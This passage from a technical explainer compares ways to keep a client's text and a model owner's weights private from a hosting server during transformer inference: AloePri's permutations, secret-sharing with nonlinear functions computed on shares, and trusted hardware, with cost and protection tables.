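GELU and similar functions give the wrong result if their inputs are mixtures of features, so AloePri uses a permutation inside the feed-forward layer. It also rescales the numbers that do not pass through the function. By Lin and colleagues' formulas, the keys cancel before this step, so the host sees nearly the true activations in shuffled order. Only the noise and small approximation errors keep the host from matching sorted values.

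Mixing also complicates normalisation because it changes the size of a row. AloePri corrects for the average change, which introduces a small error for each row.

Lin and colleagues tested AloePri on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion weights. Accuracy fell by 0 to 3.5 percent, and the model ran about as fast as it did without protection. Several published attacks, including one based on token frequencies, recovered fewer than 5 percent of the tokens. Some earlier methods that disguise only the data reduced accuracy by over 30 percent and still let attackers recover more than half of the tokens.

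Lin and colleagues prove limits on how much information leaks, using a new variant of differential privacy, a framework for measuring the protection that noise provides. But they aim for adjustable security against attackers with limited resources, not a guarantee against the strongest possible attacker.

The hospital could not use AloePri as it stands, because the client needs the original weights. The software company could disguise its own model and give its clients the secret token table. The host would then have a model whose input and output tokens are encoded. But the host could get the table from any client, or by registering as a client itself, and would then have a working model again.

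### Hiding the weights and activations with cryptography

Closing both leaks cryptographically requires giving up both of Centaur's shortcuts. The owner would secret-share the weights, and the servers would compute softmax, GELU and LayerNorm on shares.

The host would then see only random-looking shares and masked numbers, so the proof of the client's privacy against the owner would also apply to the host. The host would also lack a working model, because it would hold only one share of each weight matrix.

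The servers could also give up just one shortcut. Luo and colleagues' timings for BERT-large on a local network give a rough estimate of how long each choice would take, using Centaur's times for the unchanged steps and Puma's for the others. The two middle estimates ignore changes in the amount of shuffling.

| Weights | Nonlinear functions | Time | What the host gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted | On shuffled activations | 10 s | The text and a working model |
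| Secret-shared | On shuffled activations | about 20 s | Shuffled activations |
| Permuted | On shares | about 228 s | A working model |
| Secret-shared | On shares | 238 s | Neither |

Hiding the weights adds about 10 seconds, while hiding the activations adds more than 200. Newer protocols such as SHAFT and SIGMA compute the nonlinear functions much faster than Puma, so the overhead would be lower today.

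Hiding only the weights is not enough. If the owner started from a public model, the host could use that model to test guesses about the text. Even without a public model, shuffled activations can reveal weights, as Li and colleagues showed on small models.

Hiding only the activations makes sense if the model is public. The client's text would have full cryptographic protection, and both servers could use the ordinary, unpermuted weights. They would still avoid the messages that secret-shared weights require.

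Giving up both shortcuts would also make more work for the client. In Centaur, the client prepares Beaver triples only for attention, but secret-shared weights would require them for every linear layer too. For a 128-token text in BERT-base, this would add about 85 megabytes to the client's upload, even if the servers generate most of the random numbers. To prepare the triples, the client would have to do about as many multiplications as the linear layers require, which is a heavy load for a client that is outsourcing the computation.

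The nonlinear functions need much more prepared data, such as SIGMA's keys. A separate dealer could supply this data, but only if it did not collude with either server. The result would also be slightly less accurate than Centaur's, because protocols that compute these functions on shares usually approximate them.

### Trusted hardware

The host could instead run the whole ordinary model inside an enclave, if the owner and the client trusted the hardware and its manufacturer.

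Running the model on protected hardware is much faster than using cryptography. Lin and colleagues cite PipeLLM, which uses graphics processors with built-in protection and reduces throughput by less than 20 percent on models with 13 to 175 billion weights. But many data centres still have older graphics processors without such protection. Some systems combine these older processors with a protected central processor. Lin and colleagues point out that the constant transfers between the two processors prevent common optimisations, such as storing keys and values.

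### The remedies compared

The table assumes the parties follow the protocol and do not collude. "Order only" means the host has every weight but does not know its original position. The host can find the position too if the owner started from a public model.

| Remedy | Is the input hidden from the host? | Are the original weights hidden? | Is the host denied a working model? |
|---|---|---|---|
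| New permutations | No | Order only | No |
| Noise, with Centaur's fixed order | Probably not | Order only | No |
| Noise, with a new order for every row | Resisted the one attack tested | Order only | No |
| Cascade | Partly, since each node reads some tokens | No | No |
| AloePri | Mostly, in tests | No, the model is open | No |
| Secret-shared weights only | Not if the model comes from a public one | Not reliably | Not reliably |
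| Nonlinear functions on shares only | Yes, with a proof | Order only | No |
| Both on shares | Yes, with a proof | Yes, with a proof | Yes, with a proof |
| Trusted hardware | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
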